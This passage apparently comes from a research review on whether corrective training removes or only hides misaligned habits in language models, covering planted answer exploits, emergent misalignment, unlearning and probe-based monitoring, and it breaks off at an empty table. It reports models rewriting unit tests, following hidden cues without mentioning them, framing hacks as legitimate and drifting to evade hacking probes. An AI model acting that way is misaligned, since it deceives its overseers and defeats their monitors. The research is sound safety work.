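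## The overwriting view: some corrective training removes the behavior

The overwriting view holds that some corrective training destroys the machinery behind the old behavior, and that the choice of training method decides whether this happens. In the wrapper, bypass and redistribution views, that machinery stays mostly in place. The best evidence for overwriting is an unreviewed 2026 technical report on ongoing work to remove hidden objectives from language models. The researchers tried five training methods on the same planted exploits and got very different results, though their evidence is purely behavioral.

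### Five attempts to remove a planted exploit

The researchers took 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and added a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was Python code that seemed to come from the grader, XML metadata containing an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. They then used SFT to train models to give the cued answer. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B chose it on every test question and almost never mentioned the cue.

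To remove the habit, the researchers retrained the models on the same pool of questions and the same kinds of cue, this time with the correct answers. They used SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and self-distillation. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with a learned prediction of the score. In self-distillation, the model serves as its own teacher. The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the exploit rate, here the share of questions on which the model gives the planted answer. Each cell lists the reductions for the grader, metadata and authority exploits, in that order.

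| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5 / 73.6 / 70.6 | 93.3 / 87.8 / 94.4 | 89.0 / 87.5 / 90.0 |
| DPO | 0 / 3.7 / 0 | 2.5 / 0.6 / 0 | 1.0 / 68.0 / 2.0 |
| GRPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53.1 / 57.2 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 0 |
| PPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 49.7 / 75.4 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.5 / 0 |
| Self-distillation | 8.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 70.4 / 22.5 / 11.4 | Not reported |

SFT worked in all nine conditions, while DPO failed in eight. Reinforcement learning results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On Llama's grader exploit, GRPO removed 82 points in one run, 77 in another and none in a third, and individual PPO runs removed up to 98. Neither GRPO nor PPO had any effect on the authority exploit in any model.

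### When every sampled answer cheats

According to the training logs, reinforcement learning stalled because every answer in the failing runs had zero advantage at every step. The researchers call this zero-variance collapse.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and each gets +1 if it is the true answer and −1 if it is the planted one. If all eight are the planted answer, the group's mean score is −1, so each answer's advantage (its score minus the mean) is zero. GRPO scales every update by the advantage, so the weights don't change.

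| Answers in the group | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of an honest answer | Advantage of an exploiting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 exploiting | −1 | 0 | None in the group | 0 |
| 7 exploiting, 1 honest | −0.75 | 0.66 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 exploiting, 4 honest | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

A single honest answer is enough to push the model strongly toward honesty. It also makes honest answers a little more likely in later groups, so a run that starts to shift tends to continue, while a run that never samples an honest answer never starts. PPO can stall for a similar reason, because once its learned prediction is −1 on every question, no sampled answer does better or worse than predicted.

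The researchers checked how rare honest answers were by sampling eight answers to each of 30 prompts at several temperatures (a higher temperature makes sampling more random). At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, none of the answers were honest. At 2.0, one Llama model gave at least one honest answer to two of the prompts and another did so for three, while Qwen still gave none.

Two groups out of 30 is about one honest answer in 120 at double the normal temperature. If the choice is a single token with two realistic options, doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so at the normal temperature this model would answer honestly about once in 14,000 attempts. One pass through 2,000 questions with eight answers each, or 16,000 attempts, would therefore produce roughly one honest answer, and whether the model ever started to learn would depend largely on luck. That would explain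 why GRPO removed the behavior from the first Llama model and failed completely on the second, although the two had looked almost the same in the sampling test.

He and colleagues report a result that fits this account: GRPO alone left Qwen3-4B with an exploit rate of 74.8%, but one epoch of SFT beforehand brought it down to 1.3%. (The two projects are not independent, since the same GitHub account hosts both.)

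The report's explanation of the effect of group size is less convincing. On the metadata exploit, GRPO removed the habit entirely when it sampled eight answers at a temperature of 1.5, but removed none of it with sixteen. The researchers suggest that the extra samples dilute the signal. By the advantage formula, though, one honest answer in a group of n has an advantage of √(n − 1), which contributes √(n − 1)/n to the group's average. If honest answers occur with a small probability p, the probability that a group contains one is about np, so the expected push toward honesty is about p√(n − 1). That is 2.6p for eight answers and 3.9p for sixteen. Larger groups should help, so the reversal was more likely due to chance.

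### When the loss is low and the habit intact

DPO failed for a different reason, which the researchers call margin saturation. The loss converges while the probability of the exploit stays the same. When DPO follows another training stage, its reference is usually the model it starts from, as in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). If DPO were used to remove cheating, the reference would be the model that cheats.

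Suppose this model gives the planted answer almost every time and the true answer once in a million. DPO training raises the true answer to once in a thousand. In the notation of the first section, P is now 1,000 and N is 0.999. With β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.001. The pressure on the model is proportional to 1 − s, where s is the output of the logistic function, and 1 − s has dropped from 0.5 to 0.001. Training has nearly stopped, but the model still gives the planted answer 99.9% of the time. SFT's loss, by contrast, depends on the probability itself. Its loss on the true answer would still be 6.9, and its pressure, which is one minus the probability of the true answer, would be 0.999.

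The researchers support this explanation with a sweep over four values of β, three training lengths and three combinations of model and exploit. DPO removed nothing in 35 of the 36 settings and 0.6 points in the other. They conclude that the failure is structural. But the sweep included β = 0.01, where saturation should be weak. In the example above, 1 − s would fall only from 0.5 to 0.48. Something other than saturation must have limited DPO at low β. The cause may be that the gradient is also proportional to β, or that the updates were too few or too small.

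The loss curves from GPT-OSS-20B are also weak evidence about saturation in standard DPO. The reported DPO loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss can't go below zero, and it starts at 0.69 when the reference is a copy of the model in training. Those runs must have used a different loss or added a term to the standard one.

DPO can change a model's behavior, even when nobody intends it to. In the experiments on GPT2-medium, where the preferred answers were already the model's own first choices, it cut toxicity by more than half. In *Objective Matters* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became easier to jailbreak as it trained on school mathematics. Its vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO, more slowly with a KL penalty, and most slowly with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model. The objectives hardly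 differed with small amounts of training data. DPO's weakness in the hidden-objectives report is probably specific to models that almost never give the preferred answer.

### How honest examples could reach the pathway

SFT on honest answers damages the cheating mechanism because the cleanup data contains the cue. The mechanism therefore fires during training, and gradient descent changes whatever contributed to the wrong answer. Many of the earlier studies instead found corrections that worked around the original mechanism.

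In the toy model from the first section, the push toward cheating is the input times the key times the value, 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. A small increase in the key raises the push by six times that amount, and a small increase in the value raises it by twice that amount. Each of the 180 earlier neurons, with an activation of −0.1, has an influence of magnitude 0.3. In one step of plain gradient descent, the change to each weight lowers the push in proportion to the square of that weight's influence. That gives 36 parts for the key, 4 for the value, and 180 × 0.09 = 16.2 for the earlier neurons together, so about 71% of the correction falls on the cheating neuron. With 2,000 earlier neurons, the share drops to 18%.

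In this calculation, the loss function only scales the whole step, so SFT and DPO would divide the correction between the neuron and its inputs in the same way if they acted on the same answer token. Real training differs because of the optimizer, any penalty for moving away from a reference, and the different tokens the methods act on. Still, the calculation suggests that SFT's advantage may come mostly from how long it keeps pushing the weights. A method that pushes at nearly full strength until the honest answer becomes likely will move the weights further than one whose push weakens earlier. In the counting experiments, too, the large updates were the ones that damaged the original mechanism.

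### Reading erasure off an exploit rate

The researchers claim that SFT erased the planted objective. They base this on a comparison with models that never had the exploit, tested on the same kind of cued question. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| | Grader | Metadata | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 33.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Clean model after ordinary SFT | 27.8% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
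| Exploit planted, then SFT cleanup | 34.3% ± 6.9 | 26.4% ± 7.4 | 29.4% ± 13.5 |
| Exploit planted, then DPO cleanup | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

The second row is the fairest comparison for the third because both groups of models had further SFT. Their averages are close, but the spread in the authority column is wide enough that a sizable part of the habit could remain.

Other numbers in the report fit the claim less well. Before the researchers planted anything, Qwen3-4B had an exploit rate of 19.3% for the grader cue and 13.3% for the metadata cue. After SFT cleanup, the rates were about twice as high, at 37.5% and 26.4%. The researchers also tested the two smaller models on held-out questions before a later stage of training. On those questions, the exploit rate after SFT cleanup averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, compared with 6% to 38% in the main results for the same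 two models.

GPT-OSS-20B instead ended up far below its baseline. Before it was trained to follow the three cues, it already followed them 91.5%, 88.5% and 98.0% of the time. SFT cleanup brought the rates down to about 10%. This large correction reduced a tendency the model already had, so it can't be a return to the original state. More likely, the model learned to treat the cues as unreliable.

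The researchers acknowledge that the cleanup also had an unusual advantage, because it used the same pool of questions and the same cues that had planted the exploit, with the labels corrected. SFT is well known for making models forget earlier training on the data it overwrites, so its lead may partly reflect this overlap. The developers of the coding model would know that it special-cases tests, but not every kind of prompt that triggers this. The researchers leave open whether the methods would rank the same if the cleanup used general safety data.

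As the toy models showed, even a perfect match with the clean model would not tell us whether training removed the behavior or bypassed it. The report's later training stages use benign data, so they don't show whether a cleaned model relearns the exploit faster than a clean model learns it.

### A persona turned down

Some internal evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data, to find features in the model's middle layer that had become more active.

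The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behavior. Among the models the researchers examined, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

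They then corrected the model with a small amount of SFT. After 35 steps of four examples each on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned. The persona feature's activation fell along with misalignment, but after the health training it did not return to its original level.

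By the end of training, the model corrected on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one corrected on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses the fine-tuning more effectively, while data from elsewhere mainly suppresses its spread to other behavior. This fits the hidden-objectives report, where the successful cleanup used matching data. Even with secure code, some misaligned behaviors on a broader set of 179 prompts had not fully returned to baseline after 180 steps.

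The persona feature isn't direct evidence about erasure, because it existed before the misalignment. Wang and colleagues could steer the original GPT-4o into misalignment with it, so the correction didn't need to delete it. Fine-tuning changed how strongly ordinary prompts activated the feature, and the correction reduced that activation. In the first section's terms, the correction weakened the tendency but left the representation in place. Full removal would mean undoing whatever connection the insecure code had built between ordinary prompts and the persona. The feature activity that remained after the health training suggests that part of this connection survived, possibly with no visible effect. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was malicious, the feature was already clearly more active while the model's misalignment score was still 0%.

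Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature brought misaligned models back to nearly their baseline rate of misalignment. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a model can nearly match a clean baseline while keeping the weights that cause the misbehavior.

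Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheated on unit tests by modifying them, skipping them or hardcoding the answers. This model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but the persona feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. They report re-alignment only for the insecure-code model, so it is unknown whether correcting the cheating would also make the feature less active.

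### Training objectives and refusal

If the training method determines whether a behavior disappears, different methods might also change the model's internals in recognizably different ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, looked for such differences in refusal. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each model: plain SFT, SFT on answers that include a chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO.

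For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. All three methods moved this direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions differed from one another. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning version's. Adding reasoning to the examples therefore changed the representation of refusal more than adding a preference term did.

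Patching showed larger differences between methods, but these depended on the model. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after plain SFT, and it worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP block in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO looked alike, with every component tested promoting refusal to a similar degree. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three methods.

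Models trained with ORPO were the most resistant to attack. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate in Llama was 47.8% with SFT and 21.8% with ORPO. In Gemma, it was 44.2% with SFT and 3.4% with ORPO. But the two methods differed in training data as well as objective. SFT used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

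These results support part of the overwriting view, since the training method affects how a network carries out the behavior it learns, but they don't show whether training removes an old behavior. Nguyen and colleagues trained refusal into models that had little of it, and did not test whether the base model's willingness to comply remained after training. Their ranking of methods also differs from that in the hidden-objectives report, where SFT did best and preference training worst. ORPO includes an SFT term, which might prevent the stall seen with DPO, but ORPO was not among the five methods in the report.

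### Matching outputs and starting afresh

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether matching a clean model's outputs amounts to removal (this is a different Lee from the author of the toxicity study). They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on only the English half. To try to remove Korean from the first model, they trained it to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the model now seemed never to have learned Korean.

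Then they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, using several learning rates and recording the fastest recovery. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The same thing happened with models that had learned multiplication and division and then matched an oracle that knew only addition and subtraction. Judged by outputs, these corrections were far more complete than one that only matches an exploit rate, yet something useful for relearning the lost ability survived. The experiment doesn't show what survived, but it rules out full erasure.

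The researchers also used distillation, training a randomly initialized student network to match the outputs of the same oracle. The student had no old weights in which a dormant mechanism could persist, and it relearned the missing ability about as slowly as the oracle did.

A perfect oracle is rarely available, so the researchers next replaced it with a model whose unwanted behavior had been suppressed by ordinary unlearning. One of their three unlearning methods raises the loss on the unwanted material, another pushes the model toward uniform guesses on it, and the third scrambles the model's internal activations on it. Distilling each suppressed model into a fresh network slowed relearning in every case, sometimes to nearly the speed of a model trained on filtered data. Students resisted relearning less well when their teacher was worse. In arithmetic, this happened with the method that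 scrambles activations, which left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the uniform-guess method.

Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried partial damage. They shrink the suppressed model's weights and add random noise, setting each new weight to

(1 − α) × old weight + αβ × noise

where α controls the overall damage and β the amount of noise. They then repair the damaged model by distilling from the undamaged one. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A little damage already helped in the language experiment, where α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference, but in arithmetic the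 benefit began at around 0.55. Simply fine-tuning the corrected model is like choosing α = 0, which leaves all the old weights as the starting point.

On a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%. The researchers suspect they repaired the model on too little text, equivalent to 0.015% of its original pretraining data.

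These experiments removed whole areas of ability, such as a language that made up half of the pretraining text. A reward hack is much smaller, and a fresh student of the corrected coding model would still learn the ordinary programming skills that special-casing relies on. Under a weak grader, it might quickly learn to special-case even if it inherited nothing of the old pathway.

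## Does a surviving representation mean a surviving behavior?

Suppose the developers of the coding model train a probe to detect special-casing, correct the model, and find that the probe still fires. On the wrapper view, this could be evidence that the habit survived, since Jain and colleagues count a capability as present whenever a linear readout can recover it. But the result also fits the overwriting view, because the corrected model may merely know what special-casing is, as any competent programmer does. Recent experiments on reward hacking, all on small models, suggest that such a result is very weak evidence that the habit survived.

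### One direction, three models

In an April 2026 study, researchers used GRPO to train two small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems where the models could rewrite the code that tested their answers. After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. With the same training but no write access to the tests, the rates were 2.5% and 1.9%.

To see how the models represented cheating, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of short statements for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. In one shortcut pair, both speakers face a metric that rewards closing support tickets. One decides to close them without fixing anything, and the other decides to fix the underlying problem. The researchers compared activations on the two halves of the pairs to find a direction for each concept in the base model, the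 model trained without access to the hack, and the model trained with it. The directions in the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the base model.

The statements aren't about programming, and the models only had to read them. A direction extracted this way reflects how a model distinguishes sentences about gaming a metric from sentences about honest work, which it can learn from ordinary text in pretraining. RL changed how often the models hacked but not that distinction. So if the direction is unchanged in a corrected model, we can't infer from it whether the model is closer to the one that hacks 2.5% of the time or the one that hacks 99.9% of the time.

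What can differ is how strongly a particular answer activates the direction. If h is the model's activation while it writes an answer and d is the direction, the answer's score is

(h·d) / |d|

Suppose both models have the same direction d, (0, 1). If h is (2, 0.3) in the clean model and (2, 4) in the hacking model, the scores are 0.3 and 4. In the experiment, scores along the shortcut direction followed the hacking rate closely. Scores along the deception direction rose only modestly and overlapped considerably between hacking and honest answers.

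Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested how well a classifier can detect reward hacking from a model's activations. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of gaming an evaluation, with the gaming examples making up 0% to 100% of the data. They trained the classifier on activations from the 0% and 100% versions and tested it on the versions in between, using GPT-4o's judgment of each answer as the ground truth. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The classifier's training labels recorded only which version of the model produced the activations, so it may have partly learned the style of the two datasets.

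Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not answer the question about the corrected coding model, because it measures what the model is doing in the current answer. Once the model writes honest solutions, the classifier's scores should fall whether the pathway to special-casing is gone or just inactive. In the first section's terms, the score tracks the tendency and the direction is part of the representation, so neither measures the pathway.

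### Recognizing an exploit

A model's knowledge of an exploit is also a poor predictor of whether it will use it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used RL to train coding models with a test program that a submission could fool in three known ways. The system prompt described all three. One version of the prompt also said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks, and this addition delayed the hacking and reduced it modestly.

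They then gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a quiz of six two-option questions, without looking at its activations. They sampled each answer 48 times from the model before RL and 48 times from the model trained under the disapproving prompt. Both versions identified the exploits as reward hacks. The model had this knowledge before it hacked and kept it while hacking, so finding the same knowledge after a correction would not show that the hacking had survived.

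The wording of the question affected the model's answers more than the training did. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about somebody else's submission, the model called the exploit a hack. When they asked about a solution the model was considering, some answers described the same exploit as a safeguard against reward hacking, and RL made these answers more common. The model's reasoning during the tasks showed the same pattern. Under the disapproving prompt, 61.2% of its confirmed hacks came with reasoning that presented the hack as legitimate, and another 37.1% with reasoning that did not mention the hack.

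Hu and colleagues also tested whether knowledge is enough to produce the behavior. In a second setting, they trained models on synthetic documents that explained how the test program worked, then applied RL with a prompt that never mentioned hacking. When other models used these models' code as a reference, many copied the hacks. Models trained with only the documents or only the RL passed on almost none.

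### Readable but unused

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears outside cheating. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and decomposed it into sparse-autoencoder features. The features closest to the probe's direction often did not affect the model's behavior. Features chosen by both their direction and how active they were flipped the behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as features chosen by direction alone. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the computation behind probe readings in two model families and found no causal overlap between the circuits that encode a concept and those that generate the output.

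The usual way to check whether a model uses a feature that a probe finds is to remove the probe's direction and see whether performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Elazar and colleagues' use of this check. But a corrected model has already stopped special-casing, so removing the shortcut direction produces no change to observe. To test for a dormant pathway, researchers have to add a signal and see whether the behavior comes back, and that test is much easier to pass for the wrong reason.

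### When the signal goes missing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a behavior is gone because a probe no longer detects it. Suppose the toy model's residual stream has three numbers, the second number carries the push toward special-casing, and the probe detects cheating when that number exceeds 3. Before training, the stream on a cheating prompt is (2, 6, 0), so the probe detects cheating. Training changes the stream to (2, 1, 5), and a later layer now adds the second and third numbers together. The probe no longer detects cheating because the second number is only 1, but the total push is still 6.

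Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed a shift of this general kind in Qwen3-4B. Their coding environment let the model overwrite its tests, and the reward included a penalty whenever a probe on the model's activations flagged an answer. The probe scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating hacking. The paper defines representation drift as the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the base model's, so a negative value means that the trained model gets a lower hacking score. With a probe trained on data from other settings, the drift averaged −0.24, and most of these runs still ended in hacking.

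Wong and colleagues also tried a probe trained on examples of this particular hack, and it kept hacking low. But in a set of runs with new random seeds, the drift was −0.32, as large as with the weaker probe. They cite these runs as an example of a model learning to evade a probe even when hacking doesn't become common. A low reading from such a probe would not indicate whether the model had stopped cheating, had never started, or could easily start.

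This drift arose because the probe was part of the reward. Fine-tuning on honest solutions puts no such pressure on the model, although Chopra's experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning also moves features. The risk is greatest when developers use the same probe to train a model and to check the result. Fitting a new probe to the corrected model would detect a signal that has moved, but, as before, a positive result may show only that the model knows about the exploit.

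Probes can also be weak in layers where a signal affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, though a linear probe could barely read the count there. A probe read the count accurately in the final layers of the same network, but patching the object activations there had no effect.

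### A model that never had the behavior

If adding a signal makes a corrected model misbehave, that doesn't prove the behavior was there all along. Nadaf (2026) shows why in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Nadaf extracted the relevant directions before any such fine-tuning. He had the model write a response under a neutral system prompt, then read that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected only who the model took to be speaking. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a small set of directions, the persona subspace. He then either added this subspace to the original model's activations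 or removed it during fine-tuning, and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on narrow bad data | 27.7% | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuned with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, subspace added at the largest planned dose | 45.4% | 0% |

The last row matters most here because a model that had never seen the bad data became more misaligned than the one trained on it. If someone had corrected the fine-tuned model, added the subspace, and seen the misalignment return, the result would have looked like proof that the behavior survived, even though adding the subspace also misaligns the untouched model. Wang and colleagues had already steered the original GPT-4o into misalignment, and Nadaf's experiment adds a graded dose and a random control. The experiment covers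 only one model, and removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the subspace may carry more than misalignment.

Comparing the corrected and untouched models across doses makes the test informative. As Nadaf increased the dose in the untouched model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. If a corrected model reached 19.8% at the dose that produced only 0.3% in the untouched model, something that helps the behavior along must have outlasted the correction. If both models responded the same way at every dose, steering would give no evidence of persistence. It would not prove erasure either, because the pathway might respond to a different signal.

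Nadaf applied a similar test to an edit that was supposed to remove the subspace from the model's weights. If the edit had removed it, bringing out the misalignment should have taken a higher dose, but the edited model began to respond at the same dose as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the region the edit had cleared.

Activation patching needs the same comparison, because Prakash and colleagues' patches gave Llama-7B the accuracy of a fine-tuned model without the training. Copying activations from the hacking version of the coding model into the corrected version might likewise produce special-cased code just because the two share a base model, especially in late layers, where the activations already contain most of the answer. Evidence for a surviving pathway would be activations that restore special-casing in the corrected model but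 don't produce it in a clean one.

A clean model can also misbehave without any internal intervention. Hu et al. showed a few submissions from a hacking model to models they had not trained to hack, then asked them to solve other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked 51.5% of the time after three examples and 84.9% after ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Cheating by a corrected model after it sees such examples is therefore weak evidence that the habit survived correction, unless the same model resisted the same examples before it learned the habit. He et al. also found that Qwen3-4B followed planted hints on 19.8% of questions before any training to do so.

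*Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the comparison using only behavior. The researchers first made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behavior. Under ordinary prompts, the resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers. Under a system prompt related to coding, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. The original GPT-4o gave none, so even this small rate shows that the correction did not return the model to its original state.

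Steering along a random direction guards against a different error, mistaking a side effect of steering, such as longer reasoning, for evidence about a cheating mechanism. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20B while it worked on programming tasks containing a planted cheat. The main direction, which the paper calls task badness, becomes more active as failed attempts accumulate. A random direction also affected cheating, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer before acting and so solve more tasks honestly. Steering along task badness also changed how often the model ran out of room before finishing its reasoning, from 22 of 541 prompts at one end of the steering range to 147 at the other. A random control can't rule out an effect that any copy of the model would show. Ruling that out requires testing a copy that never had the behavior.

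### The earlier evidence by this standard

The counting experiments give the strongest evidence that a behavior survived. A matching control for the pruning result would run the same search for useful deletions in a model that had never learned to count a's, but such a small deletion could hardly have created the ability. The retraining experiments already include controls of this kind.

It is harder to tell whether the unsafe behavior survived in the artificial safety models. Jailbreaks got them to carry out unsafe requests almost perfectly, but safety training had kept rewarding them for carrying out safe requests, which used many of the same operations. A model pretrained only on safe requests might also have managed some of the unsafe combinations. If so, part of the jailbreaks' success would reflect general skill at the operations, which safety training did not try to remove.

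The toxicity studies support a narrower claim than their interventions suggest. Comparing weights directly is enough to show that GPT2-medium's toxic value vectors were nearly identical before and after DPO. The key-scaling test also needs a clean model for comparison, a GPT-2 that never learned to be toxic. Since the toxicity came from pretraining, that would require training a model from scratch on filtered text. Yang and colleagues patched in the other direction, imposing the corrected model's activations on the original, so their results explain the suppression but provide little evidence about what could be revived.

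A clean comparison takes much less compute for reward hacking, because the behavior appears during RL. The April study already included clean models, which went through the same RL without write access to the tests. Its researchers did not correct the hacking models, though, so nobody has yet compared a corrected hacking model with its clean counterpart by steering or patching both.

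## Does the corrected behavior return under further training?

Retraining tests whether ordinary gradient descent brings a behavior back. This is closer to what happens to a model after release than steering or patching, where a researcher tries to bring the behavior back by intervening on activations. He et al. ran the most complete set of retraining experiments, on the hint-following model from the first section and on a second model they had trained on insecure code.

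Researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In 80% of these, a hint such as fake grading code or a professor's opinion pointed to a wrong option. The example answers began with normal reasoning, then mentioned the hint and a decision to follow it, continued with more reasoning as a cover, and ended with the hinted option.

Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers cut the model's exploit rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. When the model was fine-tuned again on the original cheating examples, the rate rose to 7.5% after 500 examples and 35.5% after 2,000. In a separate run, fine-tuning on 6,000 worked solutions to math and programming problems, unrelated to the hints, raised it to 11.1%.

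Retraining on 2,000 examples took about 16 updates, while teaching the model the habit in the first place took about 190. This difference may not show a fast return, because GPT-OSS-20B followed hints on 26.1% of questions before anyone trained it to cheat, and it might have climbed from there to 35.5% just as quickly.

### The first few tokens

He and colleagues suspected that ordinary corrections are too shallow to last. They took the idea from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer.

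Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by teaching it little more than how to begin one.

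To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues used KL divergence to compare the chat model's and the pretrained model's predictions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Starting the chat model's answer with a few harmful tokens raised the share of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised that share from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This fine-tuning also changed the predictions most at the start of the answer.

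The researchers attribute the problem to how the model is trained. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what it would write next.

These measurements concern output probabilities, but they suggest something like a bypass. Safety training mainly made the model unlikely to start a harmful answer. Once such an answer has begun, the model would still continue it much as it did before the training. To address this, Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often made the model more robust to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO done in stages also extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. Between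 the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

### Training from halfway through a cheat

Cheating on hints has no telltale opening, because the model notices the hint in the middle of its reasoning. He and colleagues therefore generalize the argument from early tokens to any state that the corrected model rarely reaches on its own. Their method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), trains the model from such states in three steps:

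1. Sample 50 answers to each prompt from the cheating model and store those that end in the planted option.
2. Optionally, train for one epoch with SFT on honest answers.
3. Run GRPO from several starting points. For each prompt, the model answers from scratch and also continues two stored cheating answers, cut off at random points up to 256 tokens in. It writes four continuations from each start. A continuation earns +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one, and the method discards any other wrong answer.

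PEARL computes advantages separately for each starting point. Only the tokens the model wrote itself affect the update, so the stored text provides context without training the model to reproduce it.

The extra starting points let more groups of answers contribute to training. Suppose a partly corrected model cheats by following the hint in one answer out of 100 when it starts from scratch. A group of four answers then contains a cheat about 4% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal. Suppose also that the model cheats half the time when the answer already reads "Wait, I just noticed the hint". Then 87.5% of groups contain both honest and cheating continuations, and each of those groups trains the model back toward cheating.

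The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B. Prefix-SFT is a supervised version of the same idea. The researchers cut a stored cheating answer short, append a corrective sentence and an honest solution, and train only on the appended text.

| Correction | Right after correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
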